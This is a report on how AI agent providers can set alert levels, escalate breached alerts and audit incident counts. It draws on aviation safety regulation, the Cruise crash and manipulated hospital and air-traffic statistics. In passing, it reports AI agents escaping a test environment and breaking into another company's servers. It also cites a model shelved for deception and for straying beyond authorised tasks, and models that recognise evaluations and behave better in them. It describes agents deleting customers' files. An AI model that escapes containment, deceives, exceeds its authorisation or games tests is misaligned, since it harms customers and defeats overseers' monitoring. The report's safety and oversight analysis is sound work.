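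Errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success causes $200 million in damage. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors were independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 9, so it could be anywhere from about $4 million to $360 million. If the experts shared an optimistic bias and all four estimates were too low by a factor of 3, the true figure would be 81 times higher, or about $3.2 billion.

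Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can find out where they disagree. Finding those disagreements is a good reason to build such a model, but it is not enough to support an alert level. The aviation agencies put new reports of height deviations into their model every year, so the estimate rises when controllers' mistakes last longer. In the cyber models, the regularly measured input is the AI model's test score. If criminals doubled their attempts, the estimate would stay the same until someone revised it.

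*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models have to rely heavily on experts because there are few precedents, and notes that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert estimates. But nuclear engineers also have long failure records for pumps and valves. AI risk models have little comparable data, and they also miss any kind of attack that nobody thought to include. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for AI systems whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people give them.

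### Capability tests as stand-ins

Most developers use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. These thresholds have an advantage for rare harms because a developer can test a model against them before release, without waiting for harm to occur.

The score still has a margin of error. If a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, or 30%, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way, assuming the tasks are a random sample of similar ones. A developer with an alert level of 35% could not be confident that the model was below it. The test also stops being useful once a model solves every task, since a more dangerous model would get the same score.

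More seriously, a test score does not measure risk. Murray and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy, partly because they leave out how attackers behave and how abilities combine. They also point out that a developer cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce risk unless it measures risk. If the invented provider's next model did twice as well on a hacking test and its safeguards also became twice as effective, the score alone would not show whether customers were in more danger.

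A capability test can support an alert level for the ability it measures, but a low score should not count as proof that a catastrophe is unlikely. A provider would do better to test the model with the tools its agents have and include tasks that need several abilities at once.

### Why AI failures are not independent

The rule of three treated each of the 240 million tasks as an independent trial, but one model does all of them. If the model has a flaw that appears only in certain circumstances, such as when a popular program is updated, every copy may fail when those circumstances arise.

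The number of different circumstances then matters more than the number of tasks. Suppose the relevant software changes once a week, and each change either exposes a catastrophic flaw or doesn't. A clean year is only 52 trials, so under the rule the probability for each new week could still be as high as 3 in 52, or nearly 6%. Running the agents on ten times as many tasks would not lower this figure.

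Failures that happen together also make averages misleading. Eight serious incidents every month is the same average rate as 960 in one month every ten years. A provider with the second pattern would have a 74% chance (e^−0.3) of seeing no incidents in its first three years, but one bad month could then overwhelm its customers and anyone trying to help them.

Adding a second AI system as a check helps less than it might seem, especially if it is a copy of the first. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program and ran a million tests on them. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Butler and Finelli later used this result to argue that engineers could not avoid the limits of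 testing by running several versions side by side. Two models trained on similar data may also share mistakes, so a provider should measure how often its agent and its monitor fail on the same task.

Attackers make matters worse because they respond to what the provider does. A criminal who finds a prompt that works will use it again and tell others, whereas altimeters don't fail more often when someone finds a gap in air traffic control. The worst of the 100,000 prompts in the earlier example worked once in 60 attempts, so by the rule of three in reverse, 180 attempts would give a 95% chance of success. Jones and colleagues left out attackers who adapt their prompts to the model, so their forecasts may be too low for the people a provider worries about most.

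A model may also behave better when it detects a test. More testing would then make the provider more confident in the wrong answer.

### Which methods can support an alert level

An alert level needs a figure that someone can measure repeatedly and that is likely to change when the danger does. That figure doesn't have to be an accurate probability of catastrophe, which none of these methods can yet provide for AI.

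| Method | Can it support an alert level? | What the invented provider could use |
|---|---|---|
| Counting catastrophes | No, the first alert would come after the harm | None |
| Precursor rates | Yes, for the precursor itself | Four intrusions into industrial control software in a quarter |
| Forecasts from tests | Provisionally, for behaviour visible in an answer | A forecast of 1 in 1,000 or more for the worst prompt in the coming month |
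| Expert risk models | Not yet | None, though a model can help to choose the other levels |
| Capability tests | Yes, for the ability tested | An agent that completes four of five steps in a simulated attack on a power grid |

The provider should use the three possible alerts together, since each can miss things that another may catch. The capability test can give a warning before release and the forecast can give one as usage grows, while the precursor rate shows what agents are doing in real use. But all three could fail to trigger if the provider's monitor, agents and tests shared a serious flaw. The provider should therefore limit how much damage one flaw can do, for example by releasing each new model to a small share of customers first and by keeping some controls that don't depend on AI.

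## Deciding what a breached alert triggers

When an indicator crosses its alert level, the right response could be anything from correcting a spreadsheet to shutting down a service. A provider should decide most of its responses in advance, because when an alert is breached the people in charge will also be worrying about customers and revenue.

### Higher lines and more senior people

ICAO treats an alert as the start of an evaluation rather than a finding of failure. Its 2018 manual says successive alert lines often match levels of management and degrees of urgency. It does not say which manager should handle which line, but Annex 19 requires each company to define which levels of management may decide whether a risk is tolerable.

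There is a good statistical reason to involve more senior people at higher lines. Suppose the invented provider's true rate of serious incidents is double the usual 8 a month in 1 month out of 50, and normal in the rest. The chance that an alert reflects a real doubling is:

chance that the alert is real = 0.02 × D ÷ (0.02 × D + 0.98 × F)

D is the chance of reaching the line in a month when the rate has doubled, and F is the chance of reaching it in a normal month.

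| Serious incidents in the month | Chance that the rate has really doubled |
|---|---|
| 12 or more | 14% |
| 14 or more | 30% |
| 17 or more | 70% |
| 20 or more | 94% |

An analyst can reasonably spend a day investigating an alert set at 12 incidents, though the cause will usually turn out to be chance. A chief executive should not withdraw a product over it. The same count is more likely to reflect a real deterioration just after a launch, when deteriorations are more common. If the incident rate doubled in 1 out of 10 post-launch months, an alert set at 14 incidents would indicate a real increase 70% of the time.

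### What a company may settle by itself

Someone also has to decide when the authority gets involved. Since 26 November 2026, each state has been required to have a "surveillance policy" that sets out when companies with a safety management system may resolve certain safety issues internally. They must still resolve them to the authority's satisfaction.

ICAO used to call this an "enforcement policy" and list it with aviation legislation. It has since renamed the policy and moved it to the duties to monitor companies. The change suggests that ICAO sees internal resolution as a normal part of supervision rather than an exemption from punishment. The authority keeps its other powers. Another standard in ICAO's amendment requires states to have a documented process for resolving safety issues, "up to and including enforcement measures", and to record progress on each issue.

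Annex 19 also bars states from using voluntarily reported safety data in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings, except in cases such as suspected gross negligence or when the benefits of releasing it outweigh the harm to future reporting. States may still use the data to prevent or correct a problem. An airline that reports a rise in unstabilised approaches can therefore expect to have to fix the problem, but not normally to have its report used against it in court.

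The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois list the incidents that developers must report. They do not ask a developer to satisfy an official that it has resolved the others. An AI regulator with a surveillance policy could give the invented provider rules like these:

| Alert | What the provider may do | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Resolve it internally | Records on request |
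| Serious incidents | Resolve it internally | Notice within 3 days and a full report within 30 |
| Four intrusions into industrial control software in a quarter | Act at once, but not close the alert alone | Notice the same day |

### When a rate affects permission to fly

American rules on engine failures use numbers more directly. If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over an ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. These aircraft must therefore stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, unless the FAA authorises more. Permission for flights beyond that limit, called extended operations or ETOPS, depends partly on how often engines shut down in flight.

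eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, gives the limits for airlines. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes such rules, gives those for manufacturers. Each is a 12-month rolling average.

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Airline's limit, shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Manufacturers' limit for the world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
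| Longer | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The limits are stricter for longer flights because the remaining engine has to keep running longer. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping during a two-hour diversion (2 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000). The chance is about the same at a rate of 0.03 over three hours, or 0.02 over five and a half. These calculations assume the two engines fail independently.

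An airline must report every shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, investigate it and take corrective action that the FAA accepts. If its shutdown rate exceeds the limit, it must also review its whole operation for common causes and report within 30 days. Manufacturers must send airlines the technical information needed to keep the world fleet's rate within its own limit.

The rate is a condition for the first approval of an aircraft and engine. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, the FAA's *Appendix K* requires a rate of 0.05 or less, unless the agency approves otherwise. If the manufacturer relies on service experience, the world fleet must normally log at least 250,000 engine hours first.

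After approval, the FAA uses more judgement. It says in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) that it will not revoke an airline's permission "solely because of a high IFSD rate" (the rate of in-flight shutdowns). But if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted flying time or withdraw permission until the airline corrects it.

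Small airlines had good reason to want that promise. Ten twin-engine aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours. Two would exceed even the airline limit of 0.02. If the engines' true rate were 0.01, an airline of this size would have two or more shutdowns by chance in about one year in six. At the same true rate, an airline with 100 such aircraft would exceed 0.02 in fewer than one year in 100.

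In April 2018, the FAA restricted some Boeing 787s after Rolls-Royce found that certain blades in their Trent 1000 engines could vibrate and weaken at high thrust, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). If one engine failed, the other would have to run at high thrust for a long time and might fail too. The FAA therefore cut the permitted flying time from a suitable airport from 330 to 140 minutes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018). The directive took effect on publication, without prior consultation, and airlines had three days to change their flight manuals.

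Several of these engines had failed in the previous year, but the directive does not mention a breached limit. The shutdown rate would have been a poor guide anyway, because if one engine failed, the other was more likely to fail. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, but only on routes closer to airports, and called this an interim measure while Rolls-Royce developed a modification.

### A ladder for AI providers

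An AI provider could similarly investigate when an alert is breached, then use the evidence to decide how far to go. The deadlines below are judgement calls for a provider that has incidents every few days.

| Step | Who decides | By when | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Monitoring staff | Within 1 day | The breach |
| Investigate | Head of safety | First findings in 5 days, full report in 30 | No error found in the data |
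| Tell the regulator | Head of safety | Within 3 days of the breach | A confirmed breach, even without a known cause |
| Add safeguards | Head of safety | Within 7 days | A likely cause, or a safeguard cheap enough to try without one |
| Narrow access | Head of safety | The day the evidence arrives | Harm concentrated in one tool, type of task or group of customers |
| Roll back to the previous model | Head of safety, or a preset rule | Within 1 day of the evidence | The old model does better, or incidents reach a second, higher line |
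| Suspend the service | Chief executive or regulator, with the head of safety able to order the first 3 days | At once | A credible risk of irreversible harm, or no safe version to return to |

A provider does not have to escalate one step at a time. If an agent breaks into a power company's control software, the provider is justified in narrowing access the same day, while the investigation is just beginning.

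The data check should cover duplicate reports, changes in the number of tasks and any new classifier or reporting button. It needs a short deadline because it is the step where staff can most easily stall. If they find no error within a day, they should treat the breach as real.

The FAA's 30 days would be too long to wait for first findings, because a doubled rate would bring 8 extra serious incidents a month.

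The Cruise case shows why a company has to tell the regulator early. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi ran into her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. In 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

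A provider that reports within three days will often not know the cause yet. It should say so and hand over everything it has, including whatever looks worst.

In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had taken the milder step of asking the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. A smaller fleet will have fewer crashes, but each car still has the same faults. The car that later dragged the pedestrian was part of the reduced fleet. Narrowing access works better when it removes the ability that causes harm, as when the FAA kept the 787s off the most remote routes.

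A provider can also limit what a model does without turning customers away. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). These safeguards were not a response to a breach, but a provider could have similar rerouting ready and extend it to more requests after an alert.

Mistakenly rerouting a task does fairly little harm. The invented provider's classifier wrongly flags about 2,000 harmless tasks a month, and the customers who submitted them would get a less capable agent instead of a refusal. Some might have legitimate work that the weaker model can't do, so the provider would still need a way for them to appeal.

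If a new model caused the breach, rolling back to the old one is usually better than suspending service, because it removes the extra risk and lets most work continue. But a rollback doesn't protect against a new type of attack that works on both models, and the provider has to keep the old model ready to run. It may also disrupt customers who have built their systems around the new model.

A model is easiest to stop before launch. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

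This shows that a company can stop a major release on its own judgement, despite the commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a model that millions of people already used, because customers did not yet rely on GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI could keep working towards the next version.

### Automatic or discretionary action

A provider could commit to taking some of these steps automatically when an indicator breaches its alert level. The main advantages are speed and credibility. An automatic rule can reroute requests in seconds, while managers may need days to agree. It also prevents managers from finding a new reason to wait each time.

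Most AI developers have left themselves free to decide how to respond to a breached alert. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. The researchers accept that this flexibility may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with little way to predict what a company will do.

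A firm promise is not enough if the company can withdraw it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited that decision in a statement against the company in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A serious argument for dropping such commitments is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and the world may be no safer if they are less careful. But a commitment to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company most, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to abandon it. A provider that wants people to believe it will follow an automatic rule should put the rule in its contracts with customers or give an outside body the power to enforce it.

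False alarms are the most obvious drawback of automatic rules. Suppose the invented provider suspended its agents for a week whenever serious incidents reached 17 in a month. If the alert were false, customers would lose a week's work when there was no problem to fix. If the rate had really doubled, the suspension would prevent about 4 incidents and stop 4.7 million tasks. Rolling back to a sound older model instead would prevent about 2, since the old model would still cause some, but nearly all the tasks could go ahead.

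Some of that lost work may matter for safety. If the service stopped overnight, patients could wait longer at a clinic that uses agents to book urgent appointments. The provider should therefore know which customers depend on the service for safety and agree on a fallback with them beforehand.

Harsh automatic penalties also give people a reason to hide events. If a service has had 16 serious incidents in a month, an employee who knows that one more would shut it down would be tempted to classify the next as minor. The FAA met a milder form of this problem when it proposed limits on engine shutdowns. Many comments asked it to count fewer events or soften the consequences of a high rate. Some were reasonable, and the FAA agreed not to count cases in which an engine restarts without any action by the crew. But it is harder to agree on a neutral definition of what counts when so much depends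 on the total.

Providers can apply ICAO's distinction between correcting and punishing when deciding what a breached alert triggers. The automatic actions should protect customers without cutting the bonus of whoever reported the problem, and the heaviest penalties should be for concealing problems.

The invented provider could automate the data check, the start of the investigation and the notice to the regulator, since a false alarm there wastes only staff time. It could also automate rerouting and rollback, which are easy to reverse. It could make suspension the default if investigators have not found a cause or an effective safeguard within 10 days. The affected service would then stop unless the chief executive signed a written reason to continue and sent it to the regulator. The chief executive could still prevent an unnecessary shutdown, but could not keep the service running by putting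 off the decision.

The rule can be stricter for new models. The FAA makes meeting a rate a condition of approval, but after approval it treats a missed rate mainly as a reason to investigate. An AI provider could do the same. A new model that failed a preset test would not launch, regardless of sales plans. If the company thought the test was wrong, it could change the test for the next model and publish its reasons.

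### Closing an alert

An alert should stay open until someone other than the people who made the fix agrees that it worked. A single month with few incidents is weak evidence that it did. If the invented provider's underlying rate were still 16 incidents a month, it would have 11 or fewer in 13% of months by chance.

A two-month test works much better. The provider could close the alert if it had no more than 22 serious incidents in two months. If the rate had returned to 8 a month, the provider would pass 94% of the time. If the rate were still 16 a month, it would pass only 4% of the time. The result would be provisional for another 60 days because some reports arrive late.

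The provider should also require evidence about the cause, since a rate can fall because customers have stopped using the product. It could rerun the tasks that went wrong to check that the repaired agent handles them properly. If it never finds a cause, it should say so in the closing report and keep the temporary safeguards longer.

A rate can also stay high after the problem is gone. A shutdown in June remains in an airline's 12-month average until the following June, and the FAA accepts that a small fleet may need up to a year to get back under the limit even if its repairs have worked. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could get its permits back, and set no end date for the suspension.

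Annex 19 used to recommend, and now requires, that states have a process for evaluating whether their actions to resolve safety issues have worked. An AI regulator could ask providers for the same, with a short closing report giving the cause, the fix, the test results and the name of the person who approved it.

### One breach at the invented provider

Suppose the invented provider moves all its customers to a new model on 1 March. It has 10 serious incidents that month, which is unremarkable. On 23 April, it records its seventeenth serious incident of the month.

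| Time since the breach | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 day | Monitoring staff find that two reports describe the same incident, but a new one has arrived, so the count is still 17. The number of tasks and the reporting system have not changed. |
| 2 days | Investigators find that in 10 of the 17 incidents, an agent doing a long task made a faulty copy of a file and then deleted the original. |
| 3 days | The head of safety tells the outside reviewer and makes agents ask customers before deleting any original file. |
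| 5 days | Late reports bring April's total to 20. A preset rule sends all long tasks back to the old model. |
| 30 days | The provider sends the reviewer its full report. |

The alert for unauthorised actions did not trigger because the new model took them at the same rate as the old one, about 100 per million tasks. But the new model's actions did more damage. To check this, investigators rerun the 10 tasks 20 times each on both models. The new model deletes an original after making a faulty copy in 62 of 200 runs, and the old model does so in 3 of 200.

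Ten of the incidents had the same cause. If the provider had known this, it would have counted them as one, and the total would not have reached 17. The alert was still useful because it led investigators to a fault that was harming customers several times a week.

Long tasks are only 5% of the total, and the old model can do them, so the rule does customers little harm if the rollback turns out to be unnecessary. The head of safety might still have preferred to wait, because the three late reports were about tasks from before the new safeguard, which may already have solved the problem.

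Suspending everything on the first day would have prevented about 2 more incidents before the safeguard was ready, but would have stopped 2 million tasks. Preventing that few incidents of lost files would not have justified the suspension. If the agents had been breaking into industrial control software instead, the provider should have cut off that ability at once.

The provider has 9 serious incidents in May and 8 in June. Late reports raise the two-month total to 19 by the end of August, still below the limit of 22, and the reviewer agrees to close the alert. But the old model did all the long tasks in those months, so the results don't show that the new model is safe for long tasks. The provider has to repair the new model, repeat the 200 runs and then try it on a tenth of long tasks before moving the rest back to it.

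## Checking that the numbers stay true

The provider's own staff produce the counts behind its targets and alert levels. If those counts affect bonuses, launches or the company's reputation, staff can make them look better without making anyone safer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it for control, because those who produce the data change what they do.

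### How a target distorts its indicator

Suppose the invented provider promises its managers a bonus for fewer than 72 serious incidents in a year, and by late December it has counted 73. A manager can earn the bonus by reclassifying two of them as minor. This may not feel dishonest, because an incident is serious if the customer loses more than $10,000, and the value of a lost file is a matter of judgement.

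This kind of adjustment often leaves traces. About as many losses should fall just above $10,000 as just below it. If staff recorded 23 losses between $8,000 and $12,000 in a year, chance alone would put four or fewer of them above $10,000 about once in 770 years. Another warning sign is a fall in serious incidents that roughly matches a rise in minor ones. An outsider can also compare the incident count with something the safety team doesn't control, such as compensation claims. If incidents halve and claims stay the same, someone should investigate the difference.

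ICAO lists several side effects of targets in its 2018 manual. The examples on the right apply them to the invented provider.

| Side effect | Example |
|---|---|
| Managers pursue the number instead of the improvement | They reclassify incidents in December |
| Operational targets crowd out safety | A team skips a test to launch on time |
| Quantity replaces quality | Reviewers approve twice as many tools by spending half as long on each |
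| People relax after meeting the target | Work on agent errors stops at 71 incidents |
| Departments argue over responsibility | The model team and the product team each blame the other for a lost file |

ICAO warns that targets affect behaviour most when rewards depend on them, and advises organisations to consider what unintended behaviour could follow, but it does not forbid linking targets to managers' pay. It also prefers recognition for overall improvement to recognition for meeting a single target. The provider could go further and make any safety bonus depend on an outside check of the count.

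### Air traffic errors at Dallas/Fort Worth

When two aircraft came too close together, the FAA recorded an "operational error" if the controller was responsible and a "pilot deviation" if the pilot was. Managers at each air traffic facility initially decided which it was. In 2007, whistleblowers alleged that managers at the radar facility for Dallas/Fort Worth were hiding controllers' errors.

In *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that managers had misclassified 62 events from November 2005 to July 2007, blaming pilots for 39 and recording the other 23 as "non-events". Of the 62, 52 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories.

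The facility had three radar sensors, and their measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often chose a sensor that showed enough distance between the aircraft, rather than the one that fed the controller's screen.

Comparison with other facilities made an innocent explanation hard to believe. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations that Dallas reported, or 25%, should have been classified as operational errors. At other facilities, the same was true of 14 out of 533, or about 3%, a rate that would have given Dallas fewer than one.

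An earlier investigation had found that the facility's supervisors took controllers' word for what had happened instead of replaying the radar data. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections in response, but the last one took place in June 2005. After that, officials looked at some radar data from Washington and Boston. They also asked the managers to assess themselves, and the managers reported "100% compliance".

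The inspector general concluded that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a motive. Pay was an unlikely motive because raises depended on the FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, which a single facility could hardly affect. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that had forwarded the whistleblowers' complaints, went further and said that managers misclassified events to record fewer controller errors. In August 2007 the FAA named Dallas its large facility of the year for the region, an award based partly on the number of errors.

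According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), auditors then re-examined 372 events from other facilities to look for the same problem. They found only 3 that should have been classified as operational errors, so the problem was mostly local.

The audit also found a weakness in the FAA's own targets. The agency rated controllers' errors by severity and had a goal for reducing the worst ones, but did neither for pilot deviations in the air. An event therefore stopped counting toward a target if it was blamed on the pilot instead of the controller. The auditors estimated that a third of 478 pilot deviations in 2007 would have counted as serious, and recommended rating pilot deviations too, but the FAA disagreed. An AI provider would create the same loophole if it set a target for agents' errors but not for incidents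 it blamed on customers' instructions.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the English government published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals. The ratings depended heavily on a few targets, many of them for waiting times, and the chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures showing that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported to have been waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

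In 2002–03, official figures showed that most trusts saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The official figures probably overstated performance in both years, but the survey figure still rose by 8 percentage points. The National Audit Office also found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. The targets therefore seem to have improved care, though by less than the government's figures suggested.

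Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that some hospitals met the targets by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

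Ambulance services had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In a third of the English services, inspectors found that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. At some services, a graph of response times had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it, where accurate records would have shown a gradual decline.

All four countries of the United Kingdom had the same ambulance target, so their results can be compared. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of England's 32 services met it in the year to March 2001, before star ratings, and 26 of 31 did four years later. Wales missed the target by a wide margin and lowered it, eventually to 60%. Some of England's improvement was false because of the corrected times. But Bevan and Hamblin argue that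 if nobody has any reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, so governments should build checks against gaming into the system from the start. The hospital evidence supports them. Many patients would probably have gone on waiting without targets, but some lost their sight because the targets lacked proper checks.

### How aviation protects its data

Annex 19 requires states to have a mandatory system for reports, including those of incidents, and a voluntary one for safety information that the mandatory system misses. ICAO lists the rates of mandatory and voluntary reports as separate indicators. Mandatory reports are better suited to counting because the rules define what people must report, whereas voluntary ones depend on how willing people are to report.

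People are more willing to report voluntarily when there are limits on using their reports to punish them. American pilots have a similar arrangement with airlines that take part in a joint safety programme. A team from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report and can require corrective measures but not punishment. After the Dallas investigation, the FAA introduced a way for controllers to report their own mistakes without penalty, according to The Washington Times (2008).

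Protecting people who report events can also leave some events uncounted. At Dallas, FAA inspectors forwarded some supposed pilot deviations to the joint programme without checking them. If the team decided the pilot was not at fault, it dropped the case, and nobody asked the facility whether a controller had made the mistake. An organisation can protect the person who reports an event and still count the event.

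Shared categories make it harder to rename an event. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American-led group of companies and regulators, maintain common definitions for occurrences such as runway excursions. Someone can still misapply these definitions, as the managers at Dallas did, but an outside auditor can check how events were classified against them.

The auditor also has to be independent. The quality manager at Dallas worked for the managers whose decisions he was supposed to check, and they evaluated his performance. The FAA later planned to have a separate office decide whether the pilot or the controller was responsible when aircraft came too close. It was also developing software to detect these incidents, because facilities like Dallas had relied on controllers to report themselves.

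### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows why protected reporting matters for AI companies too. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's own investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

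OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

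The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said they feared the company would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

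OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and working on safety doesn't entitle an employee to mishandle them. But the dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is right. Employees who see a colleague dismissed after working with an evaluator, and don't know exactly what he did wrong, may tell the next evaluator less.

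Clear rules on what employees may tell auditors would help both sides. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. A provider could fill this gap by agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, what employees may tell the auditor without permission. It could also have someone independent review any dismissal of a person who worked on the audit. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers.

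### How an AI provider's figures can mislead

An AI provider can improve its figures by narrowing a definition. In the invented provider's rules, an incident is also serious if a customer can't restore important data within a day. If the provider changed this to a week, its yearly count of serious incidents might fall from 96 to 70. The change may be justified, but the provider should recalculate earlier years by the new rule. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments in developers' safety frameworks had become weaker between versions. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a developer had revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it.

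Tuning a classifier to a known test can also make agents look safer than they are. Suppose engineers adjust the invented provider's classifier until it catches 95% of the 200 known test cases, while it still catches only 80% of new ones. Reviewers confirm 80 events per million tasks, as before, but the provider now divides by 0.95 instead of 0.8 and reports a rate of 84 instead of 100, so the agents appear to have improved by 16%. The provider can prevent this by regularly replacing the test cases and hiding the new ones from the engineers.

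Gaps in monitoring matter most when the unmonitored tasks are unusually risky. If the provider stopped monitoring long tasks, perhaps because customers wanted more privacy, it could truthfully report that it still checked 95% of tasks. Its measured rate would fall from 100 to 80 per million even though the agents had not changed.

Models can distort test results if they recognise a test and behave better in it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one example of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better. However, a model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave differently in it.

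Rates from real use are less exposed to this problem, which is another reason to prefer them for common failures. For catastrophic harms, the provider has to rely partly on tests. It can make the tests more realistic by building them from stored customer tasks, and it can check whether the model behaves worse when the signs of a test are removed.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should start with raw cases rather than the provider's totals, and choose which ones to sample. Suppose the provider closes 3,000 customer reports a year as minor, and the auditor relabels a random 300 without seeing the original decisions. If 3 turn out to be serious, the provider has probably missed about 30 in the year, and its true total is closer to 126 than the 96 it counted. The margin of error is wide, though, from about 6 missed incidents to 88. The auditor can narrow it by sampling more of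 the doubtful cases, such as losses just under $10,000 and incidents that staff downgraded, and weighting the results accordingly.

The records have to last until the audit. Dallas normally destroyed its radar data after 45 days, as FAA policy allowed, so investigators could not check one of the suspected errors. Under the same policy, the invented provider would destroy its records before its incident figures became final at 60 days. It should keep the records for at least a year after publishing the figures they support.

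The auditor should also get a log of every change to a definition, with the date, the reason, the person who approved it and the figures under the old and new definitions. The provider should report the share of tasks it monitored, broken down by task length, tool and type of customer, because an overall figure of 95% can hide a gap where monitoring matters most.

Finally, the auditor should compare the provider's incidents with a list from somewhere else. If the two lists are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of the true total:

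estimated total = provider's count × outside count ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose an insurer knows of 20 serious incidents involving the provider's agents, and 15 of them are among the provider's 96. The estimated total is 96 × 20 ÷ 15, or 128, so the provider may be missing about a quarter of them. The real total could be higher, because large losses are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are useful for harms that reach the news, but they will include few reports of lost files, so insurance claims and customers' complaints are a better check here.

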